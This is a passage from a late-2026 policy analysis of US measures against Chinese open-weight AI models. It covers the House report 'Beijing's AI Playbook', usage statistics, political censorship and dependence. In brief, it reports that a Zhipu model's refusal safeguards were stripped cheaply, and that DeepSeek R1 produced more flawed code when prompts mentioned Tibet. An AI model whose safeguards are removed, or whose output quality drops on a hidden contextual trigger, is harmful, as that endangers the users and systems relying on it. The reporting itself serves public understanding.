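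On 20 July 2026 Axios reported several attempts within the Trump administration to restrict Chinese open models, which PPC Land summarises. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. Two security offices considered a public warning. The White House considered an order that would have made American companies vouch for the security of any Chinese model they hosted and take legal responsibility if it led to a breach. Commerce also drafted rules under its supply-chain powers.

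Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all of these proposals. Axios' sources said the balance had since shifted, partly because White House adviser Sriram Krishnan had left and partly because of Kimi's success. According to Just Security, other proposals that summer included declaring a national emergency to restrict transactions involving Chinese models, and having intelligence agencies and financial regulators send warning letters. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought new Entity List entries looked certain. The industry's open letter appeared the same day, and no ban followed.

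One of Axios' sources described a slower approach that would last longer than a ban, using purchasing rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's threat of sanctions over distillation, also in July, fits that description. A similar proposal in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, could lead to blacklisting or to sanctions under emergency powers, according to the Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Semafor reported that Beijing had promised to retaliate against sanctions.

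The government's strictest restrictions apply to its own computers. The annual defence law of December 2025 ordered the removal of DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days, according to Lawfare. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that an order made public in October 2026 banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems.

### Leaving open models out of the review

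According to Tech Policy Press, the government's voluntary review of new models apparently exempts open weights, so it leaves out American developers such as Meta and Reflection AI as well as Chinese ones. Little else about the programme is public. Bot Mutiny reports that in a lawsuit over public records, the government refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July.

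The exemption makes little difference for Chinese models, because an American agency could not have delayed their release and CAISI tests the published versions anyway. It matters more for American models, which officials could examine before release. The exemption spares American open developers a delay, which helps them compete, but it also leaves the government with no agreed way of checking the models it wants the world to adopt.

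### Naming the companies

In November Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a milder measure, requiring American companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. Three people told Reuters that the plan was meant to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

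Reuters gave Airbnb as an example because its customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb replied that its AI runs "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models", and that approved American providers run the few Chinese ones and keep its data separate. A bare notice on a website would leave out these details, so customers might reasonably think Alibaba was reading their messages, even though a downloaded copy of Qwen on an American server sends Alibaba nothing.

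Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, welcomed the plan but said that risks remain even when companies run the models themselves. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, told Semafor that safety depends on who owns and operates the server. Sacks's point is a good answer to the fear of spying, but it doesn't address the possibility that the model itself behaves badly, which seems to be Moolenaar's concern.

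### The House investigation

On 20 November, Republicans Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, published *Beijing's AI Playbook*. The 50-page report is the fullest official case against relying on Chinese open models.

The committees' staff spent seven months on the investigation, beginning in April. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the inquiry examined where the models came from, how their developers had trained them, how companies obtained them, and whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The House Homeland Security Committee says the sources were documents, written answers and briefings from companies; classified briefings; private meetings with agencies, companies and academics; and published research. The committees chose three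 companies as case studies and called them "illustrative, not exhaustive". Bot Mutiny, which read about the first 20 pages, found no allegation there that any of the three had broken a law.

Airbnb runs its own customised versions of Qwen on servers operated by American providers. One model helps an assistant handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility".

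Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Anysphere, which SpaceX bought in August, told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

DoorDash, the food delivery company, had tried models from at least six Chinese developers and made "non-trivial" use of 25 Chinese model families, meaning it had spent at least $5,000 on computing and serving costs for each. That is a low bar for a company of its size, so the count shows that its engineers try many models but not that the business depends on them. DoorDash said it could replace most of them almost immediately, though one built into a larger system might take up to six months.

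Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer. The committees also found that American models accessed through an API could cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Uren (2026) points out in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that the committees did not calculate what it costs companies to run the models themselves.

The three companies provide some of the evidence for the committees' first two findings. The first is that American businesses use Chinese models widely but in ways that are hard to track. The second is that they do so because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. The third finding repeats the accusation that Chinese developers distilled American models, and cites a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese laboratories.

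The fourth finding is that China publishes weights to make other countries dependent on it. The chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This is more direct evidence of that aim than Xi's speech about supply chains, which was not about AI. But the researchers do not decide China's strategy, and most of the companies' behaviour has simpler commercial explanations.

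### Whether the risks are well shown

The fifth finding is that Chinese models are becoming more dangerous, in ways that ordinary tests may miss. Uren calls this part "a bit handwavy", since any AI system might have flaws that are hard to detect. DoorDash's precautions reassured him. The company treats whatever a model receives, produces or proposes to do as untrusted, and checks that nobody has tampered with the model files. These precautions would make sense for an American model too.

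The committees cite evidence that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. In November 2025, CrowdStrike reported that the share of DeepSeek R1's programs with serious flaws rose from 19% to about 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accident of training, not deliberate sabotage. The effect could matter to a company that sells a coding tool, but much less to one that summarises complaints about holiday rentals.

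The committees' other evidence is about hacking. Zhipu's newest open model could build complete attacks on its own, at a level that an American developer compared to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Someone had cut the model's rate of refusing harmful requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. The chairmen also describe the attacks on South Korean financial institutions. This evidence is serious, but it concerns what criminals can do with the weights, and the South Korean institutions would be just as exposed if Airbnb stopped using Qwen.

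The chairmen also write that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in areas such as hacking. But by their own account, Zhipu's model reached this level about five months after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, which is not very different from a six-month lag.

The comparison with Huawei runs through the foreword. A House committee warned about the company's network equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is useful as a warning about how cheap technology spreads, but less useful for forecasting the cost of removal, because replacing a model doesn't require crews to take equipment off towers. The chairmen write that replacing a model can take "months of work", and DoorDash's answers suggest that it often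 takes less.

Their stronger argument is that a model is harder to trace than a radio. Someone can download it, change it, rename it and sell it inside another product, as Cursor's customers found out, so a company may not know it has a Chinese model and can't decide whether to keep it.

### What the chairmen recommend

The report makes 12 recommendations. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the government would ban all Chinese-developed models, not just DeepSeek's, from its own systems and from work on federal contracts. It would also remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. Agencies could apply for narrow waivers, according to Bot Mutiny. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that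 the chairmen also want a standard for tracing where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", roughly a list of ingredients for software.

The contract rule would reach further than it seems to. A company that writes software for the Navy would need to know whether its programmers' coding assistant or any supplier's product was built on Kimi. Without the list of ingredients, the company would have to rely on its suppliers' word.

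The chairmen also recommend that the United States build an alternative through a national open-weight initiative. It would give American developers publicly funded computing power, shared testing facilities and the federal government as a guaranteed customer. The developers would also get lawful access to the best American closed models for training, which in practice means permission to distil them. Uren thinks this is the best idea in the report, partly because attempts to slow China's laboratories have not worked as well as Washington hoped.

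An open-weight programme may appeal to Democrats as well. Garbarino and Moolenaar will lose their chairmanships in January, and Ro Khanna, the most senior Democrat on the China committee, told Rogin and Frankel that the United States has to "lead on open-source". So far, the Democratic plans described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) are mostly for investigations, so it is unclear whether the new majority will pay for an open-weight programme.

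### Whom each measure would bind

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on companies using Chinese models | considered, not adopted | American companies |
| Public disclosure of Chinese models | under discussion | American companies |
| Ban on DeepSeek in federal systems | in force | federal agencies |
| Ban on all Chinese models in federal work | recommended by the House chairmen | agencies and their contractors |
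| More Chinese laboratories on the Entity List | considered; Zhipu already listed | suppliers of American goods and technology |
| Sanctions for distillation | threatened | anyone under American law who deals with the named companies |
| Review before release | voluntary, apparently excludes open weights | closed developers who agree to it |
| Limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies | in force since November | chip exporters and data centres |

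None of these rules binds the Chinese army or criminals in other countries. Both can download a Chinese model whatever American companies do, so the first four measures would not weaken them. Those measures have to be judged by what they do for the people who comply.

On that test, the federal rules look reasonable. The government has secrets to protect, can choose what runs on its own systems, and can afford a more expensive model. Disclosure costs little and would help with tracing, especially if companies also had to say who runs the model. A general ban is much harder to defend. It would take a cheap tool away from companies that already keep their data on American servers, and Chinese developers would lose little revenue if most users, like Airbnb and DoorDash, pay them nothing. Moonshot would lose more, because it now charges the large companies that host K3.

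Putting a company on the Entity List does not stop people from downloading its open models, because the list controls what Americans send to the company, and downloading a model sends it nothing. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025. It has since published GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate the break-in it suffered, and GLM-5.3. Sanctions could go further by forbidding contracts and payments, but copies that people had already downloaded would still work.

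Apart from sanctions that might scare off a developer's suppliers, chip limits are the only measure in the table that directly slows the development of Chinese models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues on similar grounds that Washington should neither ban Chinese models nor ignore their risks, and should act against China's AI developers themselves. However, chip limits affect only future models.

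### Where the aims conflict

In principle, the two aims support each other. If American open models were as good and as cheap as Qwen, companies would have little reason to choose Qwen, and nobody would need a ban. The conflicts come from how the government pursues the two aims.

The conflict is clearest in the proposed access to closed models. Washington wants to stop Chinese laboratories from distilling American models, while the House chairmen want American open developers to be able to distil the same models legally. Hedlin likewise suggests that closed laboratories sell distillation rights. But a Chinese laboratory could download the resulting open model and learn from it without opening fake accounts. How much this would give away depends on how strong the closed model is. Chinese laboratories would learn little from an open model distilled from last year's closed model, but that open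 model might not win many customers from Kimi either.

Rules written against Chinese models can also affect American ones. If the government made companies liable for any breach involving a Chinese model they host, customers might conclude that open models in general were a legal risk. The argument that nobody can recall published weights applies to Meta's models as well as Moonshot's. Hedlin's reason for developing American open models anyway is that Beijing would take a proposal for joint safety rules more seriously if the rules also bound those models. That is plausible, although China might be just as interested in rules that bind the stronger American closed models.

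The June directive against Anthropic also worked against the first aim, because it gave foreign customers a reason to distrust American suppliers. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* points out that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5, and that Zhipu's founder publicly lamented the sudden restriction.

Tighter chip controls suit the aim of limiting Chinese models because they slow Chinese developers without burdening most American users. Congress may add stricter controls to the year-end defence bill. Lau and colleagues report a bipartisan push to do so, after allegations that a large Nvidia customer in Singapore had helped supply restricted chips to China.

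They fit less well with the aim of spreading American models. A Brazilian hospital group that wanted to run Nvidia's Nemotron on its own machines would be the kind of customer the Action Plan is meant to attract. But since November, an exporter has needed a licence to send such a group the most advanced chips, because Brazil is one of five countries singled out in the new rule. The group could rent the chips from an American cloud company instead, but it would depend on a supplier that Washington could order to cut it off, which is a large part of what it was trying to avoid by choosing an open model.

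## Does wide use of a country's open models give it influence?

The disadvantage argument rests on the assumption that a country gains influence when foreigners build on its open models. There is evidence that Chinese models carry some of Beijing's political limits into other people's software, and that their users depend on new releases that may not come. It is much less clear that China can turn wide use into power over other governments.

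### What people mean by influence

Rogin and Frankel write that Beijing could gain undue influence over technical standards, safety rules and even some of the political assumptions in software that hospitals, banks and armies use for decades. Other writers add that China could exploit foreigners' dependence, collect their data or earn their goodwill. Releasing a model's weights openly helps with some of these aims and hinders others.

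One way a country's open models can give it influence is by shaping what people read. A model's weights determine how it answers, so every copy has the same tendency to avoid or slant a topic, even if the developer has no further contact with the user. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that the Communist Party's information control is part of Chinese models and could spread as people abroad adopt them.

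A downloaded model doesn't send users' data back to its developer, so Chinese companies see only the requests that reach their own apps and APIs. In principle, a developer could train a model to leak data when an agent program lets the model run commands, but nobody seems to have publicly shown that a major Chinese model does this.

The claim about standards is that people who adopt a model also adopt its formats, tools and methods. IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* compares this to earlier battles over railways and electric current, where the long-term winners had pioneered the standards that prevailed. Dependence would come from whatever users still need after downloading a model, such as the next version or the chips to run it. The claim about goodwill is the vaguest. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* suggests that people who build on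 Chinese technology might view China more favorably, and that Qwen's users might send business to Chinese cloud companies.

All of these depend on how many people use the models, which is surprisingly hard to find out.

### Counting downloads

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. China's share of new derivatives, the fine-tuned and adapted versions that people upload, rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026.

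A download here means any request for a model's files. An automatic test that fetches a small model every night can add 365 downloads in a year, while a bank that downloads a model once and uses it to serve a million customers adds one. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems and filtered out unusual spikes in the older data. They argue that the overall trend still holds because their other measures of use show the same trend.

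The Chinese lead comes largely from Alibaba's small Qwen models. Qwen accounts for 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads. In February 2026, six Qwen 3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had about as many downloads as all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu together. Small models are useful for testing software or running on a laptop, but few governments would feel dependent on them.

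Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, counted downloads more strictly. They counted at most one download per user per day and ignored models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching those automatically. They also included image models and other kinds of AI. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese models received 17.1% of downloads and American models 15.8%. Models from unaffiliated users and international online groups received more than half.

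Many of those users and groups repackage other people's work. If a hobbyist compresses a Llama model and uploads the result, researchers can credit either the hobbyist or Meta. Lambert and Brand's figures also end seven months later, and Chinese downloads grew quickly in that time. In both studies, China had overtaken the United States by the summer of 2025, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the method.

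*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper published in March by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reports that Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. In the month to 8 December 2025, seven of the ten most downloaded models were Chinese. The most popular was a ByteDance model, fine-tuned from a Qwen model, that writes captions for videos. This is real adoption, but a captioning tool has few opportunities to pass on political opinions.

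Research papers give a better idea of what people chose to use. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looks at papers that used only one family of models, since a paper that compares many models hasn't really chosen one. Qwen appeared in 22.0% of those papers. It made up 49.9% of the open-weight choices, and Chinese families together made up 60.5%. These figures imply that roughly 44% of the papers used an open model and about 27% used a Chinese one. Google's open Gemma models appeared in 1.9%, and OpenAI's open models in 0.7%. An earlier comparison found Chinese models common in papers but almost absent from American patents.

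### Counting traffic

OpenRouter is a marketplace through which developers send requests to many companies' models. In its rankings for the week of 5 to 11 October 2026, Chinese models received about 48% of requests, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3%, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026).

The gap looks much larger in tokens. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* reports 86.74 trillion for Chinese models and 18.97 trillion for American ones in the same week. These figures leave out more than a third of the week's 172 trillion tokens, probably because they cover only the most popular models. In the week to 22 November, six Chinese models among the top nine processed 111.16 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*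 (2026).

Measuring use in tokens favours cheap models, because developers give them the jobs that use the most tokens. The Dong-A Ilbo puts DeepSeek's price at as little as 15 cents per million input tokens and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at $4. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion tokens that October week, and Opus 5.5 processed 5 trillion. If all of these had been input tokens at those prices, customers would have spent about $6 million on the DeepSeek model and $20 million on Opus.

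OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. It served more than five million developers in late 2025 (Aubakirova and Midha, *State of AI*, 2025), but its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or run models on their own machines. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter because it attracts particular users and favours models that lack an API elsewhere.

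The rankings are also a poor guide to who handles the data. More than 40 providers offered V4.1 Flash in late November, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish report *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*. A request to a "Chinese model" may therefore go to an American server and never reach DeepSeek.

Chinese models' share of OpenRouter traffic reached nearly 60% by August, almost triple their January share, according to Rogin and Frankel. Such fast growth suggests that switching is easy. On a marketplace like this, a developer who moved to DeepSeek in March could move to a cheaper American model in an afternoon. High usage figures are therefore poor evidence of dependence. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) advise policymakers to look closely at how people deploy the models.

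### Where the 80% figure comes from

A popular claim is that 80% of American start-ups use Chinese models. Luong attributes a version of it to a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and calls it a rough estimate.

The 80% figure seems to go back to Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, who told The Economist in August 2025 that a start-up pitching to the firm with an open model had about an 80% chance of using a Chinese one. The estimate covered only start-ups using open models. Casado later put those at 20 to 30% of start-ups, which would make the share using Chinese models 16 to 24%. Both estimates are one investor's impression of the companies that pitch to his firm.

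A survey of founders also makes the 80% figure implausible. Nearly half used open-weight models from any country in their products, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*. Even if four-fifths of those founders used Chinese models, they would make up less than 40% of the founders surveyed. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies cited the survey in a July 2026 letter against restrictions, so they had no reason to choose a low number.

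### Political answers

Several experiments have put the same political questions to Chinese and American models. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), used 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused less than 3%. The Chinese models were more likely to refuse when the questions were in English, so a shortage of frank Chinese-language training text can't fully explain the refusals.

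The US government has run similar tests. CNAS writes that CAISI has published five reports on Chinese open models since January 2025 and found deep ideological alignment with the Communist Party. In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. The ratio alone does not show how often this happens, and the rate could still be low.

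Censorship can also vary by language. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English, Spanish and Arabic. If other models follow this pattern, people using a model in Chinese in Malaysia or Canada would encounter far more censorship than someone using the same model in English in Nairobi.

### Whether censorship survives a download

Like other safeguards, censorship can be applied by a filter on the developer's servers or trained into the model itself. Early users of DeepSeek's app sometimes saw a filter delete an answer halfway through a sentence. People who download the weights avoid that filter, but any censorship trained into the model remains. CAISI tested downloaded copies of DeepSeek's weights, so the slant it measured came from the model.

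Users who download an open model can train away much of its censorship. To retrain DeepSeek R1, Perplexity had experts identify about 300 censored topics and collected about 40,000 prompts about them with factual answers. The company tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 examples and reported that the model answered freely and reasoned as well as before.

Retraining a Chinese model may not fully remove its censorship. Rager and colleagues, in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), probed a smaller version of Perplexity's model and found that it resisted censorship. But a copy of the same model, compressed to save memory, again gave refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's position. Anyone who retrains a Chinese model would need to test the exact version they plan to use.

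Most users will not go to this trouble. A holiday company that fine-tunes Qwen on customer complaints has no reason to add examples about Tiananmen Square, since its customers rarely ask about it. The slant matters more in a school's AI history tutor or a news summariser. These experiments measured what the models wrote, not whether readers noticed the slant or came to believe it.

### National projects on foreign models

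Governments that want a national model often start from a foreign one. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026), whose author helped to compile CNAS's index of such projects, counts 50 efforts outside the United States and China to build large language models. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 17 started from scratch, 19 built on an existing open model and four did both.

The 23 projects that used an existing model name 36 base models in all, since some used several.

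| Base model | Company, country | Times used |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta, United States | 14 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral, France | 7 |
| Gemma | Google, United States | 6 |
| Qwen | Alibaba, China | 5 |
| Whisper | OpenAI, United States | 3 |

Chinese models led in downloads, but the governments in the index had mostly built on American ones. American companies supplied nearly two-thirds of the base models, including Llama, which Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, Greece's Krikri and Chile's Latam-GPT all used.

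Timing explains part of the difference, because the index stops in January 2026 and national projects take time to finish. Until 2025, Singapore's SEA-LION was the only project that had used Qwen. Qwen then gained one project in each quarter of that year, two in Thailand and one each in Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati model, K2-Think, came out months after the country announced a very large data centre project with American companies. Chavez estimates that, at this pace, about a quarter of new national projects could be based on Chinese models by the end of 2027.

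The Emirates chose Qwen, a Chinese model, as the base for K2-Think, but still accepted American limits on their cooperation with China, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe as a condition of getting American chips. Using Qwen does not seem to have moved the country's policy closer to China.

### A hosted American model or a downloaded Chinese one

A government that can't train its own frontier model can rent access to an American one or download a Chinese one. Either choice leaves it exposed to decisions made in the country that supplied the model.

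| | Hosted American model | Downloaded Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| If the supplier's government objects | access can end at once, as in June 2026 | the copy keeps working |
| Can the supplier single out one country? | yes | not by withholding a public release |
| The next version | arrives through the same service | may never be public |
| Who sees the requests | the developer or its cloud partner | nobody abroad, if the user runs the model at home |
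| What the user must provide | a connection and the fee | chips, electricity and skilled staff |

A sudden shutdown is the worse risk for any system that must keep running. In June, businesses that had put Anthropic's models into daily operations stopped in the middle of tasks, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. That month, Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported that erratic American controls were hindering exports of American AI. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open weights so that they could "control their fate", according to Lawfare.

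If new releases stop, the danger to users of a downloaded model builds up slowly. Suppose a ministry is running the best open model, 8 points behind the best closed one on Epoch AI's index, when this happens. If the best closed models keep gaining 14 points a year, the ministry will be 29 points behind after 18 months. Its system for sorting tax letters will work as well as before, but its cyber defenders will face attackers with much better tools.

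Chinese companies could well stop releasing new open models. In August, Cheung and Wang (2026) wrote in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Beijing was moving towards free release of basic models, security reviews for frontier models and domestic use only for the most sensitive ones. When the draft licensing rule appeared in October, CNAS (2026) saw a potential shift in China's long-standing support for open weights. Chinese companies have kept publishing models since then, but a government planning for the next ten years can't count on them continuing.

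The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that adopting Chinese models uncritically would replace one dependency with another. That is true, but the new dependency would be harder to use as a weapon. In June, Washington could restore access to one of the models for chosen partners first. Beijing cannot publish a model for Kenya and withhold it from Uganda. Ending public releases would hurt every user, including the countries it wants to impress. To threaten countries selectively, China would have to stop publishing models and offer private copies to its friends, and it would then no longer be the supplier of open models that worries Washington.

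In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that a government has the most control when it holds the weights, because no vendor can take them away. This is true of the copy it already has. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend keeping lawfully obtained weights in case a website stops offering them, and maintaining the machines to run them. They estimate that domestic infrastructure for sensitive work costs tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning a national model costs a few million more.

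Replacing a Chinese model that is no longer updated also gets easier with time. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a country would need about an eighth as much computing power to train a model as good as its old one, though the new model would still be well behind the leading ones.

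### Chips, formats and engineers

Sharma thinks that looking only at the weights misses how dependence could grow, because China could give the model away and sell the chips, cloud services and training that go with it. Sharma cites a precedent from 2006, when the Chinese telecoms company ZTE offered Ethiopia a national phone network with $1.5 billion of state credit. Ethiopia got its network but lost so much bargaining power that it later split the follow-on work between ZTE and Huawei, another Chinese company, to regain some.

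There are signs of a similar plan for AI. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model with a number format it said was meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. Chips from eight Chinese companies could run DeepSeek's latest model the day it came out in spring 2026. Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. If engineers learn only Chinese tools and governments buy matching chips, changing suppliers will become expensive even though the model was free.

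Little of this has happened yet. Sharma concedes that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, so no Chinese model is a standard. China is also short of chips for its own companies, which makes it hard to supply other countries with chips, the expensive half of the bundle. Most existing dependence is on American suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski report that about 70% of the national AI projects in the CNAS index have a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners are American.

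Luong warns that American companies could lose the ability to set technical standards. The paper's best evidence is that DeepSeek helped popularise two techniques that leading models now use, mixture of experts and step-by-step reasoning. But anyone can use a published technique without China's permission. A standard gives its owner power when others have to pay for it or need the owner's approval to change it, as with Huawei's 5G patents. Nothing comparable seems to exist for open models.

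### Which claims have evidence

The evidence that open models give a country influence is strongest for political content. Researchers have measured political slant in downloaded models, and retraining can remove much of it. Any effect on people's opinions is still speculative. Data collection is a concern for people who use Chinese companies' own services, but the spread of downloaded copies does not add to it.

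Users depend on future releases, and Beijing has started to build the legal means to stop those releases. The idea that this gives China political leverage is conjecture, as are the claims about standards. The case that wide use creates goodwill is weaker still. A Chinese analyst told Global Times that OpenRouter's rankings amounted to an endorsement of Chinese models, but developers who choose a model at 15 cents per million tokens may be choosing it only for its price.

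There seems to be no record of a government changing a vote, a contract or a law because it feared losing Chinese models, which would be better evidence of influence. The clearest use of pressure over a national AI project came from the United States. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips and, according to Sharma, withdrew the announcement within a day under pressure from Washington.
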